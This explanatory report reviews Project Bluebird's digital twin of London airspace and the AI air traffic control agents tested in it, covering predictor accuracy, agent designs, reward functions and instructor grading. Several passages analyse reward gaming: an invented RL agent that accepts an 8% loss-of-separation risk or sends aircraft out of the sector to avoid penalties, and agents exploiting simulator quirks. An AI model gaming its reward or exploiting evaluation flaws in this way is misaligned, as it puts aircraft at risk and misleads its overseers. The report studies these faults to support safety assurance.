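The 737-800 is the most common aircraft in the London centre's airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict. Pepper and colleagues took one week of traffic, starting on 1 July 2019, and simulated it from the same positions, routes and clearances, once with BADA and once with the twin's predictor in mean mode. They then compared both simulations with what the aircraft had done.

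| Mean absolute error, descending 737-800s | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed, knots | 16.77 | 22.95 |
| Rate of descent, feet a minute | 566 | 1,009 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the error, whether the prediction was too high or too low. The twin's error was 27% smaller than BADA's for speed and 44% smaller for rate of descent. Keane and colleagues' minimum standard for these predictions is that the twin beats BADA, and it does so on both measures.

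That is a lenient standard for an agent that has to separate aircraft. At flight level 300, an error of 17 knots in calibrated airspeed is roughly 25 knots in true airspeed, which misplaces an aircraft by 2 nautical miles after five minutes. An error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would exceed the vertical separation minimum. Real descent rates fluctuate during a descent, so some of the error cancels out, but the published figures don't show how much.

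Hodgkin and colleagues reported far smaller errors for the same method. Above the CAS-Mach transition, their speed error for the 737-800 was 0.4 knots, compared with 14.7 for BADA. Their errors were smaller mainly because they compared the average of the generated descents with the average of the real ones, so fast and slow flights cancelled out. They also left out descents that controllers had restricted, while Pepper and colleagues do not mention doing so for their week of traffic. Hodgkin's figure is good evidence that the twin's 737s are not too fast or too slow as a group. The error of 17 knots is more relevant to an agent deciding whether BAW123 will pass below another aircraft, because that decision concerns a single flight.

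### Comparing a whole range of descents

An agent's training also depends on how varied the simulated flights are. Hodgkin and colleagues generated 10,000 descents for each aircraft type and compared them with real flights kept out of training. Among other measures, they compared the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent, which in this model is flight level 150.

Let F(t) be the share of real descents that are complete by time t, and G(t) the share of generated ones. Two standard measures describe how far apart the two curves are:

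Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance = the largest value of |F(t) − G(t)|

Wasserstein distance = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

For the 737-800, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.158, which means that the shares of real and simulated aircraft that had finished by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. For example, 50% of the real aircraft might have finished when 66% of the simulated ones had.

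The Wasserstein distance between the real and generated descent times was 31.8 seconds. If 100 real descents and 100 generated ones are each sorted from quickest to slowest and paired in order, this distance is the average difference within the pairs. Most of it seems to be a general shift, because the two averages differ by 28.3 seconds. The twin is a large improvement on BADA, whose single prediction was 168 seconds from the real average, but a crossing aircraft still flies nearly 4 nautical miles in 28 seconds.

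The two measures are sensitive to different faults. If one generated descent in 100 takes ten minutes too long and the rest are perfect, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most 0.01, which looks excellent, while the Wasserstein distance is six seconds. If every generated descent takes ten seconds too long and real descent times vary little, the Wasserstein distance is only ten seconds, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can be large.

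Nobody has set a pass threshold for either measure. Keane and colleagues say that thresholds would depend on the aircraft type, the amount of data and the shape of the distribution. For now, they check whether the curves look similar and whether each new version of the model improves on the last. These checks are reasonable during development, but they give a regulator no grounds for refusing a poor model.

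A significance test can't determine how accurate the twin needs to be. With 1,000 real flights and 10,000 generated ones, chance would rarely produce a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.045, so a distance of 0.158 shows that the simulated descents differ from the real ones, but not whether the difference matters to an agent. Comparing real flights with other real flights would help to answer that. If 737 descents in one summer differ from those in the next by 0.05, a twin that differs by 0.158 has a clear fault. If two ordinary summers differ by 0.15, the twin represents a summer's descents about as well as the previous summer's records do.

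The project may already have a better model than these figures suggest. They match the results Hodgkin and colleagues obtained with a single normal distribution. A mixture reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to 0.086 and the Wasserstein distance to 24.3 seconds, and a normalising flow achieved 0.077 and 26.8 seconds. Pepper and colleagues quote the single-distribution results although their twin supposedly uses mixtures, so their evidence may come from a different version of the twin.

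Results also vary between aircraft types. For the King Air, a small turboprop with only 257 recorded descents, the average descent time from the normalising flow was 62 seconds off, compared with 66 for BADA and 17 for the single normal distribution. The best model for the 737 would be a poor choice for the King Air, and an average over all thirteen types would hide this.

### Scoring a range against one flight

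The distances above compare one set of flights with another, so they don't show whether the twin gave a sensible range for a particular aircraft on a particular day. Keane and colleagues propose two further measures for this, but give no results for either.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the absolute error to predictions that contain several possible outcomes:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

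In the formula, X and X′ are two random draws from the predictions, y is what happened, and E means the average. Suppose the twin gives equal chances to a descent of 12 minutes and one of 14, and the aircraft takes 14. The predictions miss by one minute on average. Two random draws also differ by one minute on average, so the score is 1 − ½, or half a minute, where lower is better. Predicting only 12 minutes would have scored two minutes, and predicting only 14 would have scored zero. The formula therefore rewards the twin for spreading its predictions when a single one might be wrong, and penalises it for spreading them unnecessarily.

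A score of half a minute is useful for comparing two predictors on the same flights, or for checking whether the twin predicts climbs more accurately than descents, but it means little by itself.

A calibration curve shows whether the twin's stated probabilities match what real flights do. For each flight, the twin predicts the time by which the descent has a 10% chance of being over, the time for 20%, and so on. The engineers then count how often the real descents were over by those times. If 10% were over by the first time, 20% by the second, and so on, the points lie on a diagonal line. Keane and colleagues want the range between the 2.5% and 97.5% points to contain the actual times for 95% of flights. They also want the range to be reasonably narrow, since a prediction of "between 5 and 40 minutes" would nearly always be right but too vague to be useful.

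Good overall calibration can hide poor calibration for some flights. Suppose five-sixths of the flights belong to an airline whose descents fall inside the twin's 95% range 99% of the time, and the rest belong to one whose descents do so only 75% of the time. The overall rate is exactly 95%, but an agent relying on that range would be wrong about one in four of the second airline's descents. The engineers should therefore draw separate calibration curves wherever they have enough flights.

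### Replaying the college exercises

The twin also copies the simulator at NATS's training college. Its accuracy is easier to check here because the college simulator has no unknown aircraft masses or hesitant pilots. If the twin receives the same starting positions, winds and clearances, its aircraft should follow almost the same paths as those in the college simulator.

Pepper and colleagues tested the digital twin on 31 training exercises. Trainees had completed each exercise 32 times on the college simulator, giving different clearances each time. The researchers fed the logged clearances into the twin at the original times and measured the distance between each simulator aircraft and its counterpart in the twin every six seconds. College instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically. They expected errors below these limits to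 have a negligible effect on the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well below both limits.

Each of those averages covers every aircraft, every radar update and every run of an exercise, so one aircraft could be 6 miles out of place without changing the average much. Carvell and colleagues looked at individual aircraft in the three assessment exercises that instructors later used to judge Bluebird's agents.

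| Assessment exercise | Runs by trainees | Mean horizontal error, nautical miles | Mean vertical error, feet | Aircraft outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 | 32 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 | 37 | 7.9% |

The third exercise had the smallest average horizontal error but the largest share of aircraft outside the limits, about one in 13. The team checked these aircraft by hand and concluded that none would add an unintended conflict or remove an intended one. They had excluded aircraft that never entered the training sector or that received a clearance the twin and the agents do not currently use.

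Each limit is half the separation minimum, but this is less strict than it looks because the errors of two aircraft can add up. If two aircraft pass 7 miles apart in the college simulator and each is 2.5 miles too close to the other in the twin, they pass only 2 miles apart there. Both aircraft are within the limits, but they are in a conflict that exists only in the twin. The hand check would have missed it because it covered only aircraft outside the limits. With average errors of a quarter of a mile, this should be rare, and the team could rule it out by comparing the distance between each pair of aircraft in the two simulators.

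The replay is good evidence that an agent taking the three assessments in the twin faces essentially the same problems as a trainee at the college. The college has twelve versions of the assessment, so nine still need this check before anyone uses them. The result does not make the twin's London traffic more credible, because the replay used a different predictor and compared one simulator with another.

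### Rare flights and old records

The descents most likely to cause a loss of separation barely affect any of these measures. Suppose that in one 737 descent in 1,000, the aircraft unexpectedly stays level for five minutes, and the twin never reproduces this. The omission adds at most 0.001 to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and about 0.3 seconds to the Wasserstein distance. In a sector that handles 200 737 descents a day, an aircraft would level off like this about once every five days.

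For operational use, Keane and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with Value at Risk, a measure from finance. It gives the error that the twin stays below on, say, 99.9% of flights. Estimating this takes many flights, because only about one in 1,000 has a larger error. The 41,011 recorded descents of the 737 include about 41 such flights, while the 257 of the King Air probably include none.

Pepper and colleagues' test week also lies inside the predictor's training period, and they do not say whether they kept that week's flights out of training. Even if they did, the predictor had trained on other flights from the same days, with the same weather, routes and airline procedures. BADA had no such advantage, so the comparison may overstate the twin's accuracy relative to BADA's.

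The project can settle this easily by repeating the same test on a week in January and a week in 2026. If the error in the rate of descent stayed near 566 feet a minute, the objection would largely disappear. If it rose towards BADA's 1,009, the predictor would need newer data before anyone used it to judge an agent.

### Traffic that only an agent would create

All of this evidence comes from traffic that human controllers directed. An agent may direct traffic differently, and it will then depend on parts of the twin that the tests barely covered.

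Suppose the twin wrongly shows a safe result for 2% of late descents through another aircraft's level. Controllers dislike such clearances and use them in only one conflict out of 100, so the fault appears once in 5,000 conflicts when the twin is tested on historical traffic. An agent that finds that late descents usually work in the twin may use them in half of all conflicts. The fault would then appear once in 100 conflicts, 50 times as often as the test suggested.

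Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to issue clearances that work only in the simulator, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward there. An optimisation algorithm that searches for the most efficient path has the same tendency. An agent that follows rules taken from interviews with controllers should stay closer to historical traffic, which makes the existing evidence about the twin's accuracy more relevant to it.

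### Can the twin and the agent be assured separately?

Keane and colleagues assume that they can assure the twin separately from each agent, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. The twin and an agent may behave together in ways that testing either one alone would not reveal. Invented training traffic is also hard to judge without considering the agent that learns from it. Pepper and colleagues likewise leave open whether the twin and the agents can be assured separately.

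Assuring the twin separately is attractive in practice because, if one assurance case served all of Bluebird's agents, each new agent would need only its own tests. Richard Cannon of NATS told Aerospace America that with the twin in place, testing and validating agents "can take a matter of months from start to finish". That pace would be hard to achieve if every agent required a new examination of the twin.

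Much of the work of checking the twin can be shared between agents, because whether a radar record is correct or a replay contains every aircraft does not depend on the agent. Evidence for the predictor is less easily shared, because the agent determines which situations the predictor has to get right. Developers could log the clearances that an agent gives in the twin, find similar ones in the archive, and measure the predictor's errors on those flights. If the archive contains no similar clearances, they should not count the agent's success in the twin as evidence of safety.

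In a test, the predictor moves the simulated aircraft, and an agent can also use its mean mode to plan. The twin's automatic check for ensured separation also projects flights forward, with wide margins. If the simulation, the agent's plan and the separation check share an error about how a 737 descends, they fail together, as barriers do when they share a predictor. Developers would need to score the agent with an independent predictor or against real flights.

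If engineers update the digital twin, for example by improving its descent model, they need to retest the agent as well as the twin. They can repeat the twin's own tests in a few days, but the agent's existing results come from tests on the old version, and the agent may have learned to rely on a feature that the update removed.

Keane and colleagues planned to discuss joint assurance with regulators and other specialists at a workshop in March 2026. The project does not seem to have published the outcome.

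### From the twin to real traffic

The most direct evidence that the twin is accurate enough would be an agent that performed well in it and then equally well with real aircraft. No Bluebird agent has yet controlled real aircraft. Aerospace America described a first step planned for 2026, in which an agent would receive live information about aircraft positions and paths, but no result appears to be public.

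*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, which imagines a future trial in a London sector, points out that the agent learns from clean and complete inputs. Live radar and flight-plan feeds can be noisy, late or briefly absent. The agent and the controller may both fail to notice, since a flight plan that is ten minutes out of date looks exactly like a current one. Developers can prepare for this by deliberately deleting and delaying data in the twin, provided they know how often and in what way the real feeds fail.

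A live feed would test the agent's inputs and speed, but it would reveal less about its clearances. If the agent would turn BAW123 left and the controller turns it right, the real aircraft goes right, and only the twin can show what the left turn would have done. When both choose the same clearance, the real flight shows whether the twin predicted the result correctly. However, the agent behaves most like a controller in these cases, so they provide the least evidence about its unusual decisions.

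The twin can also become less accurate after a successful test, for example when an airline changes its descent procedure. Project DARTER, an 11-month study led by the Alan Turing Institute, is developing ways to check for this continuously. Digital Catapult's *UK Digital Twin Centre convenes leading universities to accelerate digital twin innovation* (2026) lists automatic data-quality checks, repeated model evaluation and detection of drift, which is a gradual change in the data or in a model's errors. The announcement came in May 2026, so results are unlikely before spring 2027. Such checks can detect a change in traffic that makes the twin inaccurate, but only after some delay, because it takes data from enough flights to show the difference.

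## Training an AI controller in the twin

Hawk and Falcon, the two Bluebird agents that NATS instructors examined in 2025, receive the same traffic information and can give the same clearances, but they choose those clearances very differently. This affects how much a reviewer can check by reading the software and how much can only be found by testing. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3 on EASA's scale, because the agents select and carry out clearances but a person can still override them.

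### Hawk: rules from controllers

Hawk's developers built its decision tree from expert interviews, instructors' comments and training material, and divided it into two sets of rules. According to Carvell and colleagues, the main rules keep aircraft apart, and the iterative rules shorten routes and reduce the time an aircraft spends below its cruising level. For example, if BAW123 has to climb through AEU666's level, the main rules might turn both aircraft slightly so that they pass well apart and can exchange levels.

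When Hawk does something odd, an engineer can usually find the branch responsible. Its typical fault is excessive caution. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) records controllers' comments as they watched both agents. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk to a slower one ahead, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that speed, a 10-mile gap takes 25 minutes to shrink to 5 miles. Hawk also kept another aircraft on a heading when it could have resumed its own navigation.

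Engineers could correct the first fault by comparing the time until the gap closes with the time the aircraft have left in the sector. They would then have to rerun the earlier exercises, because the new rule would also apply to aircraft pairs that Hawk already handles well.

A harder problem is that Hawk plans only its next clearance. Kent, De Ath and colleagues point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) that agents of this kind rely on a standard manoeuvre being safe in every situation they recognise. But a turn that separates two aircraft may put one of them in the path of a third ten minutes later.

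### Falcon: optimising whole trajectories

Falcon describes each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon finds the most efficient path for it. It then identifies the other aircraft that this path could bring too close to it, followed by the aircraft relevant to those, and optimises the plans of the whole group together.

The optimiser is an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. It generates random variations of the current plans and scores them for safety, efficiency and exit conditions. It then centres the next variations on the ones that scored best. The algorithm also adapts to combinations of changes that work well, such as moving a waypoint north while delaying a climb.

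An optimiser can find solutions that no rule-writer thought of, and it accounts for effects later in the flight. A reviewer can read its scoring formula but can't predict the plan from it. Kent and colleagues add that optimisers often produce paths that meet every constraint but look erratic to controllers, because a preference for tidy headings is hard to express as a formula. The calculation can also be too slow in dense traffic.

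Because the search is random, two runs on identical traffic may produce different plans. Developers can fix the random numbers to make a test repeatable, but then they examine only one of the possible plans. They should run each scenario many times and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Mallard: testing each plan before using it

Mallard, an agent Kent and colleagues designed for systemised airspace, combines written rules with simulation. In this airspace, aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has an outer lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side of its centreline. Aircraft stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two aircraft in opposite outer lanes remain at least 5 miles apart. Mallard can therefore choose between a few lanes instead of 72 possible headings.

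It repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It makes an efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes, ignoring conflicts.
2. It simulates the next hour in the digital twin, with different winds and delayed pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives any further instruction.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movements, relative heading and relative speed, which gives 36 classes.
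4. It tries a ranked list of remedies for that class. For two aircraft meeting head-on, the first is to move each to the lane on its own left. Mallard changes only the part of the plan that caused the conflict, then simulates the whole sector again.
5. If conflicts remain, it repairs the next one. After three repairs without success, it goes back and tries other remedies. It accepts the first plan that has no conflicts.

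If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. Its designers count this as a failure.

Mallard's clearances depend on conditions instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft rejoins its route once the conflicting aircraft has passed, even if a headwind has delayed them both. Each clearance can be traced to a conflict and a named remedy. The simulated loss of radio contact is close to the test of ensured separation that NATS teaches.

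The published algorithm counts every repair towards its limit of three. It would therefore fail if four unrelated conflicts needed repair, however easy each one was. The designers say they can raise the limit, but the search then grows quickly. With six remedies per conflict, there are 216 combinations of three repairs and 1,296 of four, and each requires a new simulation of the sector. Kent and colleagues have not published timings.

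In walkthroughs, controllers found Mallard's reasoning familiar. The agent has also resolved conflicts in a few simple scenarios, but only in the same twin it used to check its plans.

### Reinforcement learning step by step

In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to direct two Boeing 757s through an artificial sector about 120 nautical miles across. Both aircraft flew at flight level 300, and the agent could only turn them.

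The state is the information that the agent receives at each six-second radar update, here ten numbers. Four describe each of the two aircraft: the turns needed towards its next two waypoints, its distance from the centre of its route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The state does not include wind or speed and has no place for a third aircraft. A reviewer should read this list first, because the agent cannot respond to anything missing from it.

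The agent then chooses an action. It can do nothing, or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right.

The simulator moves the aircraft forward by six seconds and calculates a reward, which is a weighted sum of three penalties:

reward = r(route) + 0.3 · r(instructions) + 2 · r(safety)

r(route) = exp(−(d/6)²) − 1

r(safety) = (D/150 − 1) · exp(−(p/5)²)

Here d is an aircraft's distance from the centre of its route, D is the current distance between the two aircraft, and p is the closest they are predicted to come, all in nautical miles. The safety penalty applies while D is below 150. The instruction penalty is largest right after an instruction and disappears after a minute. Because the safety penalty uses a predicted distance, it discourages the AI controller from leaving separation to chance even when the aircraft are still far apart. Much of the earlier research penalised only actual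 losses of separation.

Each run, called an episode, lasts 30 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent receives 5 points for each of three goals it has met: bringing the aircraft to their exits at the correct level, keeping them inside the sector, and giving each aircraft fewer than 30 instructions. It receives another 20 points if it has met all three.

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimisation, compares the rewards that followed each action with a second network's prediction, and makes actions that did better than predicted slightly more likely. The agent first practised navigation for 2 million updates without the safety penalty, then trained for another 30 million with it. The second stage covered 50,000 simulated hours and took about 60 hours on a server.

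After training, engineers freeze the policy, the network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. This network is small, with about 5,200 parameters, but a reviewer could not tell from reading them when it will turn an aircraft. Its developers must specify whether the software always takes the most probable action or draws one at random according to the probabilities, because a random draw can produce different clearances for the same traffic.

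The frozen policy still turns aircraft in steps of 10 degrees, so a 70-degree turn would take seven instructions, which pilots would not want. Carvell and colleagues therefore added action-stacking, software that queries the policy repeatedly while the simulated aircraft are held in place, then combines the outputs into one instruction. In tests of navigation alone, this cut the average number of instructions for two aircraft from 14.5 to 7.2. The safety evidence has to cover the policy and this extra software together.

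### A reward that favours a small risk

Training can go wrong because of how the reward is set. Suppose the designer deducts one point for every radar update in which an aircraft is more than 2 miles off its route, and 500 points for a loss of separation. BAW123 and AEU666 are about to cross. Turning BAW123 behind AEU666 keeps them safely apart but takes BAW123 off its route for four minutes, or 40 updates. If both stay on their routes, they usually pass 6 miles apart, but in 4% of runs the wind brings them closer than 5 miles.

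| Choice | Route penalty | Average separation penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn BAW123 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Leave both on their routes | 0 | 4% of −500 = −20 | −20 |

Leaving both aircraft alone scores better, so training makes that choice more likely. The agent will accept any risk below 40/500, or 8%.

The average score hides the fault because it improves from −40 to −20 as the agent becomes more dangerous. The designer would notice the fault by counting losses of separation on their own and finding about 40 in 1,000 test crossings. A chart of the closest distance in each crossing would give another clue, since most would be bunched around 6 miles. A replay would show that the agent hardly ever turns an aircraft.

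Raising the penalty to 50,000 points reduces the acceptable risk to one in 1,250. But losses then become rare and each one outweighs 1,250 turns, so a single unlucky run can disrupt training. The agent may also avoid the penalty in another way, such as by sending BAW123 out of the sector if the software stops counting it there.

Carvell and colleagues' reward also trades safety against efficiency, although its penalty starts much earlier. If two aircraft are 20 miles apart and predicted to pass at exactly 5 miles, the safety penalty is 0.64 points per update, about the same as the 0.63 points for an aircraft 6 miles off its route. The bonuses at the end of a run do not depend on separation, so a run with a loss of separation can still earn all 35 bonus points.

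A separate safety check can remove this trade-off, but it would have to detect that separation is not ensured and then require an instruction or alert a controller. Blocking bad clearances would not be enough, because the agent in the invented example gives no clearance.

### Language models as controllers

A language model can receive the traffic situation and radio exchange as text and write the next instruction. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in realistic multi-turn exchanges. The best scored 0.31 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a human controller's. Giving the models an example transcript brought the wording of eight of them closer to a controller's but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. Performance recovered when the researchers supplied the true conversation history, which suggests that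 the models' early mistakes led to later ones.

ROUGE-L is a poor measure of safety. "BAW123 turn left heading two seven zero" shares six of its seven words with the same instruction to turn right, so it would score about 0.86 even if the left turn caused a collision. A safe solution that the human controller did not choose could score near zero. The judge's scores are therefore more relevant, and they support the paper's conclusion that the models often sound like controllers without making correct decisions. The paper recommends keeping current models outside the control loop.

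A more promising arrangement gives the language model less to decide. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes earlier systems in which a conventional solver generates the possible clearances and the language model only filters or ranks them by the controller's stated preferences. It also lists recurring problems with language models in this field, including invented facts, slow answers and sensitivity to how a request is worded. Slow answers and poor rankings are still a nuisance in such a system, but the model cannot add an unsafe clearance to the solver's list.

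### Where the practice traffic comes from

Recorded traffic has a realistic mix of aircraft and realistic arrival times, but controllers in earlier sectors have already resolved many of the conflicts. An agent may therefore practise for hours without meeting a difficult one.

Developers can create conflicts by setting parameters in the scenario generator that Pepper and colleagues describe, including the amount of traffic, the angle at which aircraft meet, the weather and the conditions at the sector boundary. They can reproduce any scenario exactly from its stored random seed. The twin also has simplified sectors whose routes form an I, an X or a Y, so that an agent can learn to handle aircraft on one route before it has to manage crossing routes.

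A third method is to describe the desired traffic in ordinary words and have a language model generate it. The request might be for four aircraft, with two crossing and one climbing through the others' levels. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) converts the sector into a network of points 20 nautical miles apart and describes it to the model in text. The model returns a route, starting time and speed for each aircraft, and can also add levels. The twin then runs the resulting scenario.

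The method was tested by asking 14 models to generate traffic for ten artificial sectors. Fast aircraft moved one point per time step and slow ones moved one point every two steps. All aircraft flew at the same level. Two aircraft interacted if they were at the same point at the same time or swapped points, so a program could count the interactions. In three tests, the models had to generate traffic with no interactions as the number of aircraft (from 2 to 30), the length of the scenario, or the number of route intersections varied. In a fourth, they had to generate between one and five interacting pairs among ten aircraft.

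| Model | Unwanted interacting pairs, 30 aircraft | Average error when asked for five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 28.4 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 3.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 1.70 |
| o3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 0 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 made almost no errors in any of the tests, so the benchmark was already too easy for the strongest models of August 2025. But the benchmark is small, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

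The evidence that models can use feedback to correct their mistakes is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated one 30-aircraft scenario in which three pairs of aircraft interacted. Gould and colleagues told the model which pairs these were, and it produced a revised scenario with no interacting pairs. They report that several models could correct mistakes this way but give no success rate.

The test can also count two aircraft as interacting when they are not in conflict. The 20-mile spacing represents the distance at which a controller might start to pay attention to a pair, so interacting aircraft may pass 15 miles apart without any instruction. Developers would need to simulate each scenario in the twin to find out whether it contains the conflict they requested.

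Developers should also check generated training scenarios for variety. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided interactions by sending aircraft along the same route one after another, and an agent trained on many such scenarios would mostly learn to manage orderly queues. The models can also produce subtler traffic problems. When asked to make a conflict harder, Gemini added a fifth aircraft at a level that a controller might have used as a safe intermediate step.

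### What to hold back for testing

Developers training an agent for one sector could hold back one week from every month of the training years, plus the most recent six months, for testing. The weeks cover every season, and the recent months show whether the agent copes with procedures that changed after its training data ended. The trajectory predictor should not train on any of these days either.

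Holding back an entire sector from training tests whether the agent has learned general techniques or the layout of one piece of airspace. This test matters if the provider wants to install the agent in other sectors. If the provider will use it in only one sector, testing on new days in that sector is more relevant.

In an influential early experiment, Brittain and Wei's *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), the aircraft started from the same positions in every run, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of speed changes. Carvell and colleagues varied the starting positions and routes of their two 757s, but they generated the training and test scenarios by the same process. Their results show that the agent can handle new scenarios of the kind it trained on, but not whether it can handle other aircraft types, such as turboprops.

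Bluebird also keeps the college's examination exercises out of practice, but agents can practise freely on about 30 others. After each examination, the developers receive detailed reports and use them to improve the agent, so an exercise that is repeated gradually becomes practice. Each examination uses three exercises, so the college's twelve versions would last four rounds without repetition.

### Rare events and simulator quirks

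The action-stacking agent's main training stage covered about 200,000 flights. If radios failed on one flight in 100,000, the agent would have seen only two failures. Developers could raise the rate to one in 100, which would give it 2,000 examples but might make it too cautious in ordinary traffic. To check for this, the test traffic should keep the realistic rate.

Developers can estimate the overall risk from radio failures by testing them separately and correcting for how rare they are. If aircraft lose separation in 3 of 1,000 simulated failures, and one flight in 100,000 has a failure, then radio failures lead to a loss of separation on 3 in 100 million flights. The real failure rate has to come from operational records. Someone still has to set up such emergencies by hand in Bluebird's twin, so creating 1,000 varied examples would be laborious.

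The twin's random climbs, pilot delays and hidden wind make it harder for an agent to learn the simulator's quirks, but the agent also needs practice with faulty inputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a drone agent that almost never allows a near collision when satellite positions are accurate. The agent learned this from rewards and accurate positions, with no explicit safety constraint, so the result gives little assurance that it will be safe when the positions are wrong.

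Developers can look for remaining quirks in the twin by running the frozen agent in a second simulator with a different aircraft model, such as BlueSky with OpenAP. If losses of separation rise, for example from one in 100 runs to nine in 100, they can compare the affected flights with radar records to find out which simulator is wrong.

### Why published results are hard to compare

With action-stacking, Carvell and colleagues' agent lost separation once in 100 test runs. A second agent, which could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, lost separation nine times after a similar amount of training. Chance variation in the test runs is unlikely to explain the difference, but each figure comes from a single trained agent, and retraining could give different results. One loss in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

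The better agent gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, to just two aircraft. This exceeds the limit of 30 per aircraft set in its reward function. Action-stacking worked well for navigation, but when the agent also had to avoid conflicts, it was still far from ready for operational use.

Other studies simplify the task differently. *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026) covers taxiing aircraft, which can stop, unlike planes in flight. It reports a 96.84% success rate at 63 aircraft an hour, one and a half times the busiest hourly traffic recorded at a Chinese airport.

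| Agent | Traffic | What it controls | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvell and colleagues' | Two airliners at one level | Heading | Runs with less than 5 nautical miles between aircraft |
| Brittain and Wei's | Airliners at one level on fixed routes | Speed | Separation of 3 nautical miles |
| The drone agent | Small drones | Speed | Near mid-air collisions |
| The taxiway agent | Up to 63 aircraft an hour on the ground | Taxi route | Head-on and proximity conflicts |

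Even results based on the same measure can be misleading to compare when the amount of traffic differs. Two aircraft form one pair, while 14 form 91. If every pair had a 1% risk of losing separation in half an hour, there would be almost one loss on average among the 14 aircraft in that time. Real risks vary between pairs, but an agent with a 2% loss rate among 14 aircraft could still be much better than one with a 1% rate among two.

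Researchers could compare agents more fairly by using the same scenarios, permitted clearances and measures. BlueSky-Gym, which *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) cites, provides shared training environments. Bluebird's researchers also intend to publish open scenarios equivalent to the college exercises, which would let other teams test their agents on full sectors with climbs, descents and coordinations.

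## Examining an AI controller by the standards set for trainees

Testing agents on the same scenarios makes comparisons fairer, but the result still depends on what the testers measure. Pepper and colleagues list the measures the digital twin calculates automatically: losses of separation, indicators of ensured separation, fuel burn, a British score for inefficient flight paths, compliance with coordinations and the number of clearances.

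These measures can score the riskier of two agents higher. An agent that clears BAW123 to climb straight through AEU666's level issues one clearance, while an agent that first stops the climb at level 290 issues two. The first agent also saves fuel and usually keeps the aircraft separated, so it scores better on several measures, although an instructor would mark its clearance as unsafe.

An agent trained on such measures can learn to take the same risk. In their action-stacking paper, Carvell and colleagues criticise an earlier, otherwise fairly realistic reinforcement-learning agent because its reward penalised only losses of separation, which left it free to make "decisions which would be judged extremely unsafe in the real world". Pepper and colleagues also accept that their automated measures don't fully capture the quality of an agent's decisions.

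Project Bluebird asks NATS instructors to watch its agents at work and grade them much as they would a trainee. The project calls this Machine Basic Training.

### The human course

Every new trainee controller at NATS takes a five-month course called Area Basic. Trainees study subjects such as law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in the classroom, and practise in the simulator on the fictional Medway sector. Medway combines features of different kinds of en route airspace, and its traffic is designed to be challenging. Trainees watch a radar display and use paper strips to record their clearances and look for conflicts.

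Instructors grade each exercise on six competencies. Safety includes ensuring separation as well as keeping to the separation minimum. Controlling means giving accurate and timely clearances, and planning means preparing for traffic that has not yet become a problem. Coordination covers agreements with neighbouring sectors, and communication covers use of the radio. Human factors include a trainee's attitude and resilience after a mistake. Trainees who pass the course still need more advanced training before they can get a licence.

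UK regulations set out what trainees must learn, the CAA adds detail, and an internal NATS index matches each learning objective to a method of teaching and assessment. Carvell and colleagues started from the 39 objectives that instructors can assess in a practical exercise, such as "Identify separation problems". Written and oral exams assess the others.

### What the agents don't have to do

The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which objectives to keep. They kept safety, controlling, planning and part of coordination, and left out human factors and nearly all of communication. They then wrote a more detailed list of behaviours to assess. Of those fully in scope, 19 concern controlling, ten planning, seven safety and two coordination. The only communication behaviour among them is transferring aircraft to the next sector in good time.

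Leaving out the radio makes the agents' task easier, and this affects safety. An agent sends its clearances as text and can send several at once in the twin. If a spoken clearance and its readback take ten seconds, a trainee needs a minute to instruct six aircraft, and the last one flies about 8 nautical miles in that time. A plan that works for the agent could therefore fail over a real radio.

The twin also updates the flight strips automatically and uses coordinations fixed in advance. Developers can switch off the simulated wind for an agent that cannot handle it, so examiners should record the wind setting with the grades.

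### How the assessor reaches a grade

The examination uses three hidden exercises of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and grades every competency on a four-point scale:

- Fully achieved
- Mostly achieved, with some minor errors
- Partly achieved, with significant errors and cause for concern
- Not achieved, with major errors or a lack of technique

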